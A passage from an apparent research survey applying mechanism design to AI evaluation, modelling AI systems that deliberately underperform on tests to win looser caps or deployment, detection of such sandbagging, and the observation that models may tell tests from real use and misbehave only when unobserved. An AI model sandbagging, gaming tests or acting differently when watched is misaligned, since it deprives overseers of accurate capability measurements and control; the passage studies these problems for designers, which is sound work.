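If the principal could see whether the agent had tried, she could, for instance, give a prize only to agents who really cannot pass. Methods for detecting deliberate failure are therefore useful to her. Bergemann and colleagues mention one that adds a small amount of noise to an AI model to bring out hidden ability.

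Suppose such a method catches the strong system with probability p when it underperforms and never flags the weak one. If the designer catches the system, she withdraws it and sets every repair to 1/2, which gives the system an average loss of 0.243. When the strong system has the larger bias, a p of at least 58% lets her use the caps she wants, 0.6 after a pass and 0.8 after a fail. If p is 30%, she can set caps of 0.682 after a pass and 0.8 after a fail. Her loss is then 0.0436, which closes about 70% of the gap between her loss with a single cap and her loss with full information.

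The designer needs much less detection if she can offer large enough rewards. In *Mechanism Design* (2012), Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues model an agent who can report anything but loses his payment if the principal catches him lying. They show that if every lie has some chance of detection, however small, the principal can make any rule truthful by paying enough. With a 1% chance of catching the strong system, the designer would need a reward of about 9.9, or 100 times what the system gains by hiding.

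Reliably detecting only large lies can be much less useful. Caragiannis and colleagues observe that when the set of types is convex, so that small steps connect any two types, a principal who catches every lie except tiny ones can make no more rules truthful than one who catches none. This is because a large lie is a series of tiny ones, so a rule that deters every tiny lie also deters the large one.

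#### When the agent can walk away

Large rewards and fines are often impossible. When Ball and Kattwinkel apply their model to a seller, they assume that a buyer who fails verification can leave without paying. Suppose buyers value a good at 10 or 6 with equal probability, and a high-value buyer can pass for a low-value one with probability α. The seller can charge low-value buyers 6 and high-value buyers 10 − 4α. A high-value buyer then gains 4α if he pays his own price, and 4α on average if he tries to pass for a low-value buyer.

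The seller's average revenue is therefore 8 − 2α. It rises steadily as the check improves, from 6 without verification to 8 with perfect verification.

She must also decide which test to give to which agent. Ball and Kattwinkel find a condition under which each type has one test that is always best for telling it from the others. When honest agents always pass, the condition requires the probability that A passes for C to be at least the probability that A passes for B times the probability that B passes for C. If A passes for B half of the time and B passes for C half of the time, then A must pass for C at least a quarter of the time. If every probability is 0 or 1, this becomes the nested range condition.

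### Two related models

Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, also study an agent who can hide options but cannot invent them, though in their model the principal makes the final choice. For example, an engineer knows which designs would work, and the firm can choose only among the designs he reveals and a few it already has. They assume that a more capable engineer has every design a less capable one has, and more.

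Suppose the firm's favorite design is worth 3 to the engineer if it comes from the smaller set and 1 if it comes from the larger set. If the firm always picked its favorite, the abler engineer, who has the larger set, would hide his extra designs. The firm's best rule gives both engineers the same payoff, between 1 and 3. In general, Gan and Li find that the firm either chooses as if it knew everything or, over some range of ability, gives no extra reward for better proposals. The designer's common cap of 0.708 has the same form.

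*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the work of Bergemann and colleagues to relationships that last several periods. One example gives a formula for how far a system underperforms when a lower score improves its chance of deployment later. Underperforming reduces the system's payoff by an amount that grows with the square of the gap between its ability and its score.

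Suppose the system's ability is 0.8, it values deployment at 1 and discounts the future by 10%. Those who decide on deployment see its score half the time. When they do, each additional 0.1 of score reduces its chance of deployment by 4 percentage points. The system underperforms by 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18 and scores 0.62.

If they always saw the score, the system would underperform by 0.36, so publishing the results more often makes them less accurate. The 0.18 shortfall is the same for every system with an ability above 0.18, so a designer who knew all these numbers could add it back to each score, but she is unlikely to know how much a system values deployment.

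### What the results assume

These models treat an AI system as an agent with stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues argue that preferences can be a compact way to describe consistent behavior, whatever happens inside the system. They cite studies in which AI models' choices often passed standard consistency tests and larger models chose more consistently. But they accept that measured preferences can depend on a prompt's wording, and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. A test would then be informative about the system's behavior in use only if the instructions were similar in both settings.

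The system must also respond to the consequences of its score. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading AI models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. They add that training could have the same effect without any planning by the system. If developers retrain systems that they catch misbehaving, those that remain may misbehave only when nobody is checking. Bergemann and colleagues do not model a system that is unsure whether it is being tested. Such uncertainty might help the designer, since a system that holds back loses out if it is already in use.

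One-sided evidence is also a strong assumption. A system can appear more capable than it is if it has seen the test questions in training or finds a way to pass without doing the task. Passing a test then no longer proves ability, and the designer could give a weak system with a large bias the higher cap.

Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the designer keeps to her announced rule, though they recognize that she might revise it as she observes the system. In the two-system example, this assumption is unnecessary if she uses only caps, for the reason Hart and colleagues gave in the professor case. Every system prefers a higher cap, so a strong system with the larger bias underperforms to pass as weak. Even without a promise, the designer would choose the best cap for the mix of systems that appear weak, which is 0.708. She does need to commit in advance to withdrawing a system she catches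 underperforming, because once she has caught it, she would rather keep it under a cap of 0.6.

Finally, the designer must know how bias and ability are related, which is hard to find out for systems more capable than any she has used. Suppose she wrongly believes that the strong system has the smaller bias. She sets a cap of 0.9 after a pass and 0.6 after a fail, and her average loss is 0.0642, compared with 0.0468 under a single cap. If she wrongly believes the opposite and sets a single cap, her average loss is only 0.0051 higher than necessary. Between these two rules, she should use the test only if she is at least 77% sure that the strong system has the smaller bias.
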